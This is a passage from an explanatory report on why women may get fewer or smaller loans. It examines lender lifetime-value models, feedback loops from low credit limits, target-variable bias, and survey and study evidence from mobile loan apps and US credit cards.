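If the woman took ten loans and the man eight, she would be worth 18.3 and he 18.2. Two extra loans would make up for her smaller loans and lower late fees.

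A borrower's later loans count only if the lender looks that far ahead. A lender that stops counting at eight loans values her at 9.7 however long she stays. A lender with a five-loan payback window ignores everything after the fifth loan, so she fails its test even if she would go on to take 20 loans.

A longer horizon can also help a borrower who is no more loyal than anyone else, because it spreads the acquisition cost over more loans. If the lender counted ten loans from both customers, the woman would be worth 18.3, which is above the cutoff of 15, and the man would be worth 29.0. A lender that approves everyone above the cutoff would then accept her, but one with money for only one more customer would still choose him.

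### How a low first limit repeats itself

The example so far takes the size of the woman's loans as given, but the lender may have decided it. Suppose a woman wants to borrow 100 each time, but the lender sets her first limit at 60, perhaps because it knows little about her or because her recorded income is low. She borrows the full 60 each time, and after eight loans she is worth 9.7 in the lender's records. With a limit of 100, she would have been worth 38.1.

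As with the card limits described earlier, a model trained on such records will rate similar applicants low. The lender then gives the next such applicant a limit of 60 as well, or refuses her because 9.7 is below the cutoff. An ordinary accuracy check will not reveal a problem, because the model correctly predicts her value to the lender at the limit she gets.

Evidence on consumer spending supports the first step in this loop. *Distribution-valued Causal Machine Learning* (2025) estimates how the distribution of a consumer's spending changes with the credit limit. As the limit rises from zero to 20,000, spending at the 90th percentile rises from 375.1 to 897.9, while spending at the 10th percentile rises only from 28.1 to 37.2. A low limit therefore mainly reduces spending on more expensive items.

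*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) uses the term *outcome feedback loop* for cases in which a decision affects an outcome before anyone observes it. In its lending example, a person with a high predicted risk gets a loan at a higher interest rate, which can make default more likely and so help the prediction come true. In the loop described here, the limit affects profit in the same way.

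Borrowers can escape some other feedback loops. In the lending model of *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), a borrower with a low credit score can raise it by repaying a loan, which also earns the bank a profit. A woman with a limit of 60 can prove by repaying that she is safe, but not how much she would borrow with a higher limit. Even if she never defaulted or paid late, she would be worth 34.2 to the lender, less than the 38.1 it could expect from a typical woman borrowing 100.

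If the lender refuses her, it gets no new information. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem in a simulation where lenders see outcomes only for the applicants they accept. Learning programs designed to treat groups fairly used only those outcomes, and they were no better at removing unfairness in the whole population than a standard program without that aim.

The loop operates only if the limit is lower than the amount the borrower wants. A limit of 100 doesn't affect a borrower who wants only 60. Smith's interviewees said that women tend to get smaller loans, but did not say whether the apps offered them less or they chose to borrow less. The loop is also weaker if a lender raises the limit automatically after each repaid loan, because the lender soon sees how its customers use more credit.

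### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

A model's *target variable* is the outcome it predicts. The choice of target can put a group at a disadvantage even if the model makes no errors. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background live further from work on average because they are poorer, this definition counts against them however accurately the model predicts lateness, even if they do better than their colleagues in other respects.

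The best-known real case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that health systems used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. The model did not use race as an input. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted each patient's medical costs in the following year. The researchers compared its scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

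The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the score that qualified a patient for the programme automatically, Black patients were sicker, with 4.8 chronic conditions on average compared with 3.8 for White patients. This was because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower spending to unequal access to care and to the way the health system treats Black patients.

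Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the programme's threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. When the model predicted total costs, 14.1 per cent of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. When it predicted active chronic conditions, the share was 26.7 per cent. Each model also predicted the other's target reasonably well, so the large effect of the choice was hard to see from overall accuracy. When the researchers and the manufacturer later tried a target that combined health and cost, the measured bias fell by 84 per cent, which is further evidence that the choice of target caused the bias.

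Lifetime value can cause the same problem in lending that cost caused in health care. A gender-blind model can predict lifetime value equally well for women and men and still rank women below men who are no more likely to repay. In the invented example, the lender already knows that the woman will default on 5 per cent of her loans and that her lifetime value is 9.7, so a more accurate model would not change her ranking.

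The two cases differ in what the user of the model wants. The health systems wanted to find patients who needed care, although they also wanted to save money, and cost was a poor measure of need. A commercial lender usually wants profit, and lifetime value is a direct estimate of it. People who think credit decisions should depend on whether the applicant will repay can object to this target, but their disagreement is about what lenders should aim for, and testing the model's accuracy cannot settle it.

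Sometimes the lender's target is wrong even as a measure of what a borrower is worth to the lender. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses the term *label bias* for cases where the outcome in the data is an imperfect record of what the model is supposed to predict. For example, a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes underestimates the disease among people who seldom see a doctor. If a woman wants to borrow only 60, the 9.7 in the lender's records is her true value to the lender, and there is no label bias. If she wanted 100 but the lender's limit stopped her, the 9.7 understates what she could have been worth, and the lender loses money by relying on it.

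### When the lender misjudges risk

A gap caused by misjudged risk can look the same to the applicant but needs a different remedy. Take the woman who borrows 100 and is worth 38.1 to the lender. If the lender's model puts her default probability at 8 per cent when it is 5 per cent, the lender values her at 10.5 and refuses her. A calibration check on women's loans would reveal the mistake, and correcting it would get her approved and earn the lender more money. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an American online lender, traces a real gap to this kind of miscalibration.

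The same check does not help the woman who borrows 60 and is worth 9.7, because the lender already has her default probability right. To approve her, the lender would have to change something else, such as its cutoff, its horizon, its fees or the size of loan it offers her.

Both problems can affect the same borrower. If the lender overestimated the default risk of the woman who borrows 60, again putting it at 8 per cent, it would value her at minus 6.9. Correcting the estimate would raise her value to 9.7, which is still below a cutoff of 15. The lender could therefore fix its default model, pass every later calibration test and still refuse her.

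## Mobile loan apps: smaller loans, better repayment and disputed value

Phone-based lending apps resemble the lender in the worked example. They make small, short-term loans, and their staff report that women borrow less than men and repay better. Two large app companies also told Smith that they use lifetime value when assessing applicants. It is much less certain that lifetime value is the reason fewer women get loans. Smith had no loan records to test this with, and in another survey, only 8 per cent of 49 digital lenders rated women as lower-value customers than men.

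### What lenders told Smith

Smith approached more than 160 people who build, run or invest in lending apps in low- and middle-income countries. She interviewed 25 of them, 18 men and seven women, for about an hour each between August 2023 and February 2024.

She asked every interviewee for data on borrowers and loan sizes by gender. None supplied any, and one said nobody at his company had ever raised the question, but more than half gave rough figures. Women were 20 to 25 per cent of borrowers at one Indian lender, 30 per cent at another and about 35 per cent at a lender in Kenya. In Mexico and the Philippines they were close to half. Several interviewees said women tended to get smaller loans.

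Interviewees agreed that women pay on time more often and default less often than men, whatever the size of the loan. "Women are just a much better bet if you are a bank," said a data scientist whose company works mainly in sub-Saharan Africa.

Smith sees a contradiction in women repaying better but getting fewer and smaller loans. She calls it a market inefficiency and a possible sign of discrimination. She suggests lifetime value as one explanation, since men's higher incomes, larger loans and late fees could make them worth more to a lender.

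Smith says only that this "may" contribute to the gap, and none of the remarks she quotes compares the lifetime value of women and men. She cites a Chinese platform that charged women more because they were less sensitive to price, but that case concerns the cost of loans, not who gets them.

### Other reasons why fewer women borrow

To borrow through an app, a person needs a smartphone, has to apply and has to pass the lender's assessment. Smith's figures cover only people who borrowed, and her interviewees gave no figures for applications, so her data can't show whether lenders approve women at the same rate as men. If women are 30 per cent of a lender's borrowers, the lender approves them at the same rate as men if they are also 30 per cent of its applicants, but at only 43 per cent of the men's rate if they are half of its applicants.

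Phone access alone could explain much of the gap. Smith cites a 2020 industry report in which women were 34 per cent less likely than men to use mobile internet in Kenya and 52 per cent less likely in India. If there are equal numbers of men and women, women make up about 40 per cent of mobile internet users in Kenya and 32 per cent in India. Those figures are only slightly higher than women's shares of borrowers that Smith's interviewees reported. The comparison is rough because the phone figures are about three years older than the interviews.

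Women with phones may also apply less often. An Indian executive told Smith that the man generally applies when someone needs a loan. Other interviewees mentioned households where the husband keeps the smartphone and the wife has a basic phone. Smith adds that some women may avoid loans, or choose smaller ones, because they are more cautious about financial risk.

An ordinary default model could put women who do apply at a disadvantage, even if it doesn't use lifetime value. Lenders estimate ability to repay from income, formal employment and steady cash flow, and women tend to have less of each. One interviewee thought housewives would probably find it harder to get a larger loan. Smith argues that a steady income may matter for a mortgage but is less useful for predicting whether someone can repay a very small loan. If she is right, the models overstate women's risk of default.

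There is some evidence of this error in other kinds of lending. Liu and Liang studied subprime borrowing (loans to people with weak credit records) and found that credit scores were miscalibrated in a way that disadvantaged women, according to Gies College of Business (2025).

Smith also observed that the gender gap varies more between countries than between companies. It was widest in India, which ranked 129th of 146 countries in the World Economic Forum's 2024 index of gender equality. Kenya ranked 75th, Mexico 33rd and the Philippines 25th. If lifetime value were the main cause, lenders that use it should have fewer female borrowers than other lenders in the same country, and Smith does not report such a difference. Differences in phone access and household customs fit this pattern better, but lifetime value could still contribute, because women's expected borrowing could also be lower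 in countries where they earn much less than men.

### A survey of Kenyan borrowers

In her Oxford doctoral thesis, completed in September 2025, Smith added a survey of people who use one Kenyan lender's app. The lender invited about 15,000 recent users in April 2024, and 342 completed the survey. About 60 per cent of the lender's borrowers are men, but Smith set quotas so that women would make up nearly half of her sample.

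The table shows the main differences. The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large in a sample like this one if women and men did not really differ.

| Kenyan app users | Women | Men | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loan, Kenyan shillings | 15,118 | 18,217 | 0.06 |
| Reported paying late | 37.7% | 45.6% | 0.19 |
| Reported defaulting | 11.0% | 15.1% | 0.36 |
| Had taken ten or more loans | 34.4% | 44.0% | 0.22 |
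| Used no other loan app | 53.8% | 35.2% | 0.001 |
| Reported getting no loan offer | 7.5% | 5.5% | 0.59 |

Women's loans averaged about $117, 17 per cent less than the men's average of about $141. The differences in loan size and repayment match what lenders told Smith, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

The only clear difference is that women were more likely than men to borrow from this lender alone. This may also explain some of their better repayment, because people who used only this lender's app were significantly less likely to pay late or default. The differences between women and men in late payment and default were not significant, either before or after Smith controlled for age, education, work and use of other apps.

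A gender-blind model can take this into account if it has data on which apps are on a phone. One of Smith's interviewees said that customers with more than 12 finance apps tend to be over twice as risky as those with fewer than five. A default model that counts finance apps would therefore rate many women as lower risk because they borrow from only one lender, even without data on their gender.

A customer who uses only one lender may still borrow rarely. The women in the survey were less likely than the men to have taken ten or more loans, though this difference may be due to chance. A lender's income depends on the number and size of a customer's loans, so a lender can earn less from a woman who uses only its app than from a man who uses three apps.

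Few women or men were refused a loan, except among rural women, 22.7 per cent of whom reported getting no offer. The sample contained only about 22 rural women, so that figure represents about five people. Rural women's repayment was not significantly worse than that of other borrowers. Smith also analysed 18,799 reviews of the app, inferring reviewers' genders from their names. Women mentioned being turned down slightly more often, in 1.12 per cent of their reviews compared with 0.81 per cent of men's.

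The survey cannot show how many women the lender turned away. It reached only people who had opened the app in the previous few months, so it missed anyone who never applied and probably many who gave up after a refusal. Only about 3 per cent of those invited responded, and more than half of the final sample had a university degree, compared with 3.5 per cent of Kenyans. Smith collected no figures on the lender's profit, so she could not calculate anyone's lifetime value.

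### How lenders rate women's value

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for private investment in developing countries, surveyed senior staff at 114 financial technology companies in 17 countries between November 2022 and February 2023. Lending was the main business of 49 of the companies. The survey, published in IFC's *Her Fintech Edge* (2024), asked how women compared with men on several measures, including value.

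| How women compare with men, % of firms | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate (49 lenders) | 2 | 40 | 58 |
| Loyalty (49 lenders) | 69 | 29 | 2 |
| Lifetime value (49 lenders) | 49 | 43 | 8 |
| Lifetime value (30 firms that tailor products or services to women) | 63 | 20 | 17 |
| Lifetime value (29 firms that do not) | 38 | 38 | 24 |
| Acquisition cost (30 firms that tailor) | 30 | 37 | 33 |
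| Acquisition cost (29 firms that do not) | 14 | 52 | 34 |

Smith uses this survey to support the idea that women can be less valuable to lenders, since only 38 per cent of firms that do not tailor their products to women rated women's lifetime value as higher than men's. However, another 38 per cent of these firms saw no difference, and only 24 per cent rated women's lifetime value as lower.

Across the two groups, 12 firms rated women lower, but only four of the 49 lenders did. At least eight of the 12 therefore had another main business, such as payments or savings, and their answers are weak evidence of whether a lender would expect to earn less from women.

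IFC defines lifetime value as the average revenue from a customer over the whole relationship. It does not subtract default losses, funding or acquisition costs, so a firm could truthfully rate women's value higher than men's and still make less profit from women, or the reverse. Respondents also may not have followed this definition closely. In interviews, lenders said women were more valuable because they repaid better and stayed longer, even though their loans were smaller. Better repayment reduces losses more than it raises revenue, so some of these lenders may have been thinking of profit.

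The answers are mostly impressions. Only 67 of the 114 firms collect any data by sex, and most of those do not use it to tailor what they offer. Since 105 firms compared women's lifetime value with men's, at least 38 did so without such data. The survey has better evidence that women repay well than it has on their value. Nineteen lenders supplied actual default rates, counting loans more than 90 days overdue. Sixteen reported a rate below 10 per cent among women, while only 11 reported one below 10 per cent for all borrowers.

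IFC warns that its sample probably contains too many firms that deliberately serve women. The sample covers less than 5 per cent of the financial technology firms in these markets, and companies with no interest in their female customers had little reason to respond. The overall ratings of women are therefore probably too favourable.

The gap between the 63 and 38 per cent figures would have halved if four of the 30 firms that tailor their products had answered differently. IFC also says it cannot tell whether tailored products make women more valuable customers, or whether firms that already find women valuable are more willing to design products for them.

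Some lenders in the survey did use their own data. Asante, which lends to small businesses in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria, found that women defaulted less and had a higher lifetime value. Juancho Te Presta, a Colombian lender, found that women applied less often than men but passed its assessment more often. It charges women about 15 per cent less per instalment, and they account for 60 per cent of its portfolio. If these companies ranked applicants by value, the ranking would favour women.

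Lenders can rate women highly and still lend to few of them. In the same survey, 27 per cent of lenders said that women made up less than a quarter of their individual customers, and 63 per cent said the same of their business customers. If most lenders are right that women customers are worth at least as much as men, low lifetime value cannot be the usual reason for these small shares. But a manager's impression of women as a group may differ from a model's scores for individual applicants, which IFC did not collect.

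### What repayment depends on

Smith traces the view that women repay better to research on microfinance, including a global analysis by D'Espallier, Guérin and Mersland (2011) and a study of borrowers' trustworthiness by Shahriar, Unda and Alam (2020). More recent figures from banks support this view. In a 2022 IFC survey of 140 client institutions, an average of 3.6 per cent of lending to women-owned small and medium-sized businesses was non-performing, compared with 4.7 per cent of lending to all small and medium-sized businesses. The second figure includes women-owned businesses, so the gap between women and men must have been larger than 1.1 percentage points.

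The repayment gap between women and men varies widely between lenders. In IFC's interviews, an Indonesian lender reported non-performing rates of 3.5 per cent for women's businesses and 3.9 per cent for men's, while a Colombian lender reported 8 and 14 per cent. In the worked example, each percentage-point drop in the default rate raises the woman's lifetime value by 5.5 dollars, so an advantage of less than half a point, like the Indonesian lender's, would do little to offset smaller loans.

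Repayment also depends on how the lender collects its debts. *Gender Differences in Reactions to Fintech Loan Collection Mechanisms* (Huang, 2024) reports an experiment with 17,545 borrowers on an online lending platform. The platform randomly assigned borrowers to receive different text messages or none. Simple reminders reduced late payment, and messages that added social pressure or a financial incentive reduced it further. Women responded more to social pressure and men more to financial incentives.

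A lender that relies on social pressure may therefore record a larger repayment advantage for women than one that offers a financial incentive. The lenders IFC interviewed attributed women's lower default rates partly to caution and partly to stronger social pressure on women to repay. IFC notes that this pressure is not always desirable.

Women's repayment advantage may shrink in hard times. A Colombian lender told IFC that women are usually more disciplined but have smaller balances and weaker support in a crisis, which can raise their default rates. A lender that uses a woman's repayments in good times to forecast years of income from her could overestimate her lifetime value.

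### Who decides how much women borrow

Neither Smith's interviews nor her survey shows whether women ask for smaller loans or get smaller offers. A pilot at one of Peru's five largest commercial banks offers better evidence, though it involved small businesses and not phone apps. It is the subject of Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega (2026), in *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?*

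The pilot ran from March 2012 to August 2013. Business owners who applied for a loan answered questions on a tablet about their personality, intelligence and integrity, and the program turned their answers into a credit score. If the score was above a threshold, the bank automatically offered a loan and based the amount on the score. If it was below, a loan officer visited the business, checked its credit record and had more freedom to choose the amount. About half of the 1,883 applicants were women.

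Arraiz and colleagues compared applicants whose scores fell just above or just below the threshold. The two groups were similar in most respects, but a rule set the loans of one and a loan officer set those of the other. The researchers used credit bureau records to count new loans from any institution over the next six months, because an approval from this bank could lead to offers from others.

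Below the threshold, women were as likely as men to get an offer from the bank, but 18 per cent less likely to take out a loan. Those who borrowed got 61 per cent less than men with similar characteristics. Above the threshold, women and men showed no statistically significant difference in approvals, loan sizes or acceptance of offers. If women had simply wanted much smaller loans, a gap should have appeared above the threshold too. Arraiz and colleagues conclude that loan officers were offering women worse terms.

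The study found no evidence that default was higher among those who got automatic loans, so the larger loans to women do not seem to have increased the bank's losses. But only 304 applicants took a loan from the bank itself, so the study could have missed a real difference above the threshold.

The pilot shows that a lender can cause women to get smaller loans than men, and that an automatic rule can remove the gap. The pilot's rule based loan size on a psychometric score, which the developers had built from past borrowers' defaults and business profits. But a rule based on the lender's expected revenue could bring the gap back, especially if the lender estimated that revenue from years when loan officers lent women less.

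### What it costs to reach women

A borrower who takes large loans and repays them may still be worth little to a lender if she was expensive to acquire. IFC compared lifetime value with acquisition cost for business loans and estimates that targeting women can be profitable even if acquiring a woman costs 40 per cent more than acquiring a man.

IFC used an average loan of $7,000 to a man's business and $4,900, or 30 per cent less, to a woman's. Revenue is 25 per cent of the loan for both. The non-performing loan rate is 4 per cent for men and 3 per cent for women, and the acquisition cost for men is 2.5 per cent.

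On these figures alone, a loan to a woman is worth less to the lender than a loan to a man. If the lender loses the full amount of every non-performing loan, it earns an average of $1,470 from a man's business and $1,078 from a woman's, before acquisition costs. Women's better repayment raises the value of the loan by $49, but its smaller size reduces it by $441.

If the 2.5 per cent is a share of the loan, acquiring a male borrower costs the lender $175. Acquiring a female borrower costs 40 per cent more, or $245. For each dollar spent on acquisition, the lender gets back $8.40 from men and $4.40 from women. Women would have to take about 1.9 times as many loans as men to equalise those returns. If IFC meant 40 per cent more as a share of the woman's own, smaller loan, women would still have to take about a third more loans than men.

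Loyalty could make up the difference, and IFC says lenders attribute women's higher value partly to it. But the figures IFC lists do not cover repeat borrowing, and IFC acknowledges that the result assumes women's value rises when a firm serves them deliberately. A Senegalese payments firm told IFC that 90 per cent of women were likely to remain active after a year, compared with 70 per cent of men. If those rates held every year, women would stay for ten years on average and men for just over three. However, the firm's figures are for payments, not repeat borrowing, and the women in Smith's Kenyan survey showed no sign of taking more loans than men.

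The calculation does support the weaker claim that lending to a woman's business is profitable, since a single loan leaves the lender $833 even after the higher acquisition cost. A lender that ranks applicants by value might still choose the man.

Some lenders spend more to acquire women as customers. A Ugandan lender told IFC that acquiring a woman cost 45 per cent more than acquiring a man, because its agents needed eight to ten minutes to help a woman install the app and about five minutes to help a man who knew some English or was used to handling money.

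Advertising to women online can also cost more. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran the same Facebook advertisement in 191 countries, offering information about careers in science and technology. They set it to reach both men and women over 18, but Facebook's system showed it to over 20 per cent more men than women.

The researchers tested several explanations for the gap, and the best was price. Advertisers compete for space on each user's screen, and on average they pay more to reach women, partly because women make many household purchases. A system that maximizes views for a given budget therefore shows an advertisement to more men, even if the advertiser has no preference. Lack of interest did not explain the gap, because women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it. The researchers also could not explain it by women's education, employment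 or general inequality in each country. Men also saw the advertisement more often on the three other platforms that the researchers tried.

The same could happen to an advertisement for loans. Fewer women would see it, and the lender would pay more to reach those who did. Lambrecht and Tucker did not test loan advertisements, though, and prices may have changed since. A higher price per click also does not necessarily mean a higher cost per customer. At an online retailer they studied, women who clicked were more likely to buy than men who did, which could justify paying more to reach them.

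A lender's cost of acquiring a customer is roughly the price of a click divided by the share of clicks that produce a customer. If a click from a woman costs 10 per cent more, and women who click are 20 per cent less likely than men to become customers, each female customer costs about 38 per cent more to acquire. Neither difference is large by itself, but together they produce almost the increase that IFC considered.

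The Financial Alliance for Women, an organisation that promotes financial services for women, sees the second difference as an opportunity. In *Gender-Intelligent Fintech Design* (2021), it estimates that financial technology firms could raise revenue by 70 per cent if women became customers at the same rate as men. The estimate leaves out the cost of attracting those women. It also seems high. If equal numbers of women and men started the process and each customer brought in the same revenue, a 70 per cent rise would mean that women now provide only about 15 per cent of revenue. Even the Indian lenders in Smith's study reported that women made up a larger share of their borrowers than that.

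Most firms in the IFC survey did not find women more expensive to acquire. Among firms that do not tailor their products or services, 34 per cent said women cost less to acquire than men and 14 per cent said they cost more. Answers from firms that do tailor them were almost evenly split. Higher advertising prices may matter less to firms that find customers through other channels, such as farmers' cooperatives or online marketplaces, where women may already be members or sellers.

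## Credit cards: balances, spending and credit limits

A card issuer sets a credit limit, but unlike with a fixed loan, the customer decides how much to borrow within it and how quickly to repay. Two people with the same limit and the same default probability can therefore earn the issuer very different amounts.

### How a card earns money

Issuers earn interest from customers who carry a balance (revolvers), fees from those who pay late or take a card with an annual charge, and interchange on every purchase. According to *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), a report to Congress by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, Americans incurred $160 billion in card interest and paid $31.3 billion in fees in 2024. About half of all accounts carried a balance. *In 2026, We're Making Bank Executives the Villains Again*, by the campaign group Protect Borrowers, puts late fees alone at $17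 billion, more than half of the fee total.

Interchange is harder to estimate. Protect Borrowers puts swipe and interchange fees at roughly $149 billion in 2024, about 4 per cent of the $3.6 trillion in consumer purchases that the CFPB reports. The fee total probably includes money that goes to firms other than the issuer, or fees on business cards. In *Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions to Consumers Who Want to Borrow?* (2018), Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues assume that issuers receive 2 per cent of purchases and spend 1.4 per cent on rewards and fraud, which leaves 0.6 per cent.

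If the issuer keeps 0.6 per cent of spending, a transactor, who pays in full each month, earns it little unless she spends a lot. A revolver who owes $1,000 all year pays $252 in interest at 25.2 per cent, the average rate on general-purpose cards in 2024. A transactor would have to spend $42,000 a year to earn the issuer the same amount, before default losses and other costs.

Agarwal and colleagues used account records from the eight largest US card banks for 2008 to 2014. The table shows the revenue and costs of new cards over their first four years, grouped by the customer's FICO score when the account opened.

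| Dollars per card | Up to 660 | 661–700 | 701–740 | Above 740 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 625 | 669 | 578 | 340 |
| Fees | 254 | 199 | 187 | 126 |
| Total income, with interchange | 953 | 971 | 863 | 563 |
| Unpaid debt written off | 403 | 552 | 524 | 261 |
| Total costs, with write-offs | 588 | 845 | 808 | 488 |
| Profit | 365 | 126 | 55 | 75 |
| Average limit at the start | 2,561 | 4,324 | 4,830 | 6,941 |

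The customers with the lowest scores earned the banks almost five times as much as those with the highest, but they started with the lowest limits. If banks set limits only by how much they earned from customers, the customers with the lowest scores would have started with the highest limits.

### Where the issuer stops raising the limit

The limits make sense once profit on the whole account is separated from profit on the next dollar of credit. An issuer that wants to maximise profit raises a customer's limit for as long as the extra credit brings in more than it costs. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, it stops at the limit L where

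q′(L) × r + R′(L) = q′(L) × c + C′(L)

Here q′(L) is how much more the customer borrows when her limit rises by a dollar, r is the interest rate and c is the cost of funding. R′(L) is the extra income from interchange and fees, and C′(L) is the extra cost, mostly from debts she never repays. Income that the issuer would receive at any limit, such as profit from selling her another product, does not appear in the equation, so it can affect whether she gets a card but not how large her limit is.

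To estimate these terms, the researchers looked for places where a bank's limits jumped at a particular credit score. At one bank, the average limit was about $2,900 for people with a score of 714 and about $5,600 for people with 715. Since a one-point difference in score means almost nothing, later differences in borrowing and profit between the two groups must come from the limit. They found 743 such jumps, covering 8.5 million new cards.

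Among people with credit scores up to 660, each extra dollar of credit led to 58 cents more borrowing on the card a year later. Over four years, that extra dollar of credit also raised the bank's costs by 29.6 cents, including 21.6 cents in unpaid debts. An extra $1,000 of credit raised their chance of falling more than 90 days behind on payments within four years by 1.16 percentage points, from 14.5 per cent. These customers were very profitable for banks at small limits, but quickly became unprofitable at larger ones.

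Among people with credit scores above 740, an extra dollar of limit raised borrowing on the card by 23 cents, but their total card debt did not rise because they had moved balances from other cards. The extra dollar added only 6 cents to the bank's costs and had no detectable effect on serious late payment. A bank can therefore gain from giving a safe customer a high limit even if she does not want to borrow more, because she may move her balance from a competitor.

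Agarwal and colleagues found that at the limits banks set, the profit from another dollar of credit was close to zero. This matches the model's prediction and is good evidence that large issuers considered profit when setting limits, as Bank One had done earlier. The study compares people by credit score, not by sex.

### The careful payer and the shared bill

An issuer has little reason to raise a customer's limit if she pays carefully and spends little. Suppose it is considering an extra $1,000 of credit for each of two customers. The 0.6 per cent margin on purchases and the operating costs of 3.5 per cent of the balance come from Agarwal and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

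If the issuer raised the first customer's limit by $1,000, she would spend another $200 a year and pay it off each month, which would earn the issuer $1.20. But there is a 0.5 per cent chance that she would run into financial trouble, draw the extra $1,000 and never repay it, which is an expected loss of $5. On average, the issuer would lose $3.80.

The second customer would carry another $400 all year and bring in $80 of interest. Funding at 3 per cent and operating costs would cost the issuer $26. He is ten times as likely as the first customer to default on the extra $1,000, so the expected loss is $50, but the issuer still gains $4. It therefore raises his limit but not hers. If he would borrow only $300 of a further $1,000, a second increase would lose the issuer $9.50, so it raises his limit only once.

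In practice, safe customers usually get high limits, as the table shows, partly because many of them turn out to be revolvers. Half of the customers with scores above 740 had paid interest on the new card at least once within two years, and an issuer cannot be sure in advance which ones will. A careful payer whose records also point to little spending is more likely to get a low limit, and her limit would be lower than that of an equally safe person who spends heavily.

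Those records can mislead an issuer about couples. Suppose a couple spends $4,000 a month, $3,500 of it on the husband's card and $500 on the wife's, and pays both bills from a joint account. At 2 per cent interchange, his card earns the issuer $840 a year and hers earns $120. An issuer that forecasts spending from each person's own records would expect seven times as much from him, although they share the same money and could easily change which card they use.

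The same thing would happen to a husband whose household used his wife's card. The practice lowers the predicted value of women as a group only if couples put their spending on the man's card more often than on the woman's. It also has less effect if the issuer can see household income or expects a new customer to move her spending to its card.

### How women and men use cards

American credit reports do not record sex, and lenders have little reason to collect it because they are not allowed to use it. Surveys provide only some of the missing data. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025* (2026) reports whether adults carried a card balance at least once in the past year, but the survey has no question about how much they owed. Someone who carried $50 for a month and someone who carried $10,000 all year would give the same answer, though the second is worth far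 more to an issuer.

Mortgage records help with this problem because US mortgage lenders do report applicants' sex. In *Decomposing Gender Differences in Bankcard Credit Limits* (2021, revised 2026), Blascak and Tranfaglia linked mortgage applications to Equifax credit records. They kept only people who had taken out a mortgage without a co-applicant, because they could not tell which of two applicants a credit record belonged to. The table gives averages for 530,122 of these people between 2006 and 2016, two years after each took out the mortgage.

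| Average per person | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income on the mortgage application | $72,000 | $99,000 |
| Credit score | 723 | 723 |
| Number of cards | 3.38 | 3.22 |
| Total card balance | $7,750 | $8,340 |
| Total credit limit | $28,544 | $30,079 |
| Limit per card | $8,359 | $9,227 |

Men owed about 8 per cent more than women on average. Most of this gap comes from people with large balances, since the medians were only 3 per cent apart, at $3,491 for men and $3,394 for women. Utilisation, the share of the limit in use, was almost the same, at 27 per cent for women and 28 per cent for men (average balance divided by average limit).

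If women and men paid the same interest rate and carried over the same share of their balances, these men would bring in about 8 per cent more interest. Neither condition is certain, partly because balances in credit records include purchases that customers are about to pay off in full. If the shares carried over were equal but women paid 21.5 per cent interest and men paid 20 per cent, women would bring in about as much interest as men.

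Some research suggests that women pay more for the credit they use. Blascak and Tranfaglia cite a 2013 study by Mottola that links women's lower average financial literacy to more costly card behaviour. Card holders' costs are generally income for the issuer, so by this measure women would be the more valuable customers. The study is more than a decade old, and interest rates and card rules have changed since.

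Smith's interviewees said that women repaid loan apps late less often than men, but Blascak and Tranfaglia found no significant difference in delinquency between women and men with credit cards at any level of income or credit score. This finding gives no reason to expect card issuers to earn more late-fee income from men, but it does not rule that out, because a customer can owe a late fee long before a credit bureau counts her as delinquent.

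The linked records contain no purchases, so they do not show whether women or men bring in more interchange. They also leave out renters and people who took out mortgages jointly. The people in the sample had higher scores, more cards and higher limits than the average American with a credit record, so gender gaps could be quite different among people with weak credit or low incomes.

Issuers may also treat women and men differently before they apply for a card. Blascak and Tranfaglia used a second data set of card offers sent by post between 2009 and 2017. Women received 2.09 offers on average and men 2.36. Among people with mortgages, women received offers at 80 to 90 per cent of the rate for men in the same income band, after adjustment for credit score, education, marital status and other factors. However, offers to women in this group advertised higher limits. Revenue and response scores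 could produce this pattern, but the data do not show how issuers chose recipients.

### The gap in credit limits

Men in the mortgage sample had an average total limit $1,535 higher than women's. After adjusting for income, credit score, age, race, state, number of cards and other factors, Blascak and Tranfaglia put the gap at $1,312, or about 4.5 per cent of the average limit.

The result depends heavily on two of those adjustments. The gap grows to $3,218 without the adjustment for income, and reverses to $317 in women's favor without the adjustment for number of cards. Women hold more cards with lower limits on each, so a woman with four cards tends to have less credit than a man with four cards, even though women's total credit is close to men's.

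The gap is also concentrated among people with high credit limits. At the 90th percentile, men's limits were more than $3,400 higher in most years. Blascak and Tranfaglia report that women's limits were about $100 to $300 higher at the median and below, although at the median the group with the higher limit changed several times over the period. If issuers expected less profit from women at every level, women's limits should have been lower across the whole distribution.

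To see where the average gap comes from, the researchers used a Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method that economists often apply to gender gaps in pay. It starts with separate regressions for men and women, which estimate how many dollars of credit go with each characteristic, such as an extra card or a higher score. It then splits the gap into three parts:

gap = (X_M − X_F) × b_F + X_F × (b_M − b_F) + (X_M − X_F) × (b_M − b_F)

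X_M and X_F are the average characteristics of men and women, and b_M and b_F are the dollar amounts associated with those characteristics. The first part is what women would gain if they had men's characteristics. The second is what they would gain if their own characteristics were associated with the same dollar amounts as men's. The third arises because both differences occur together.

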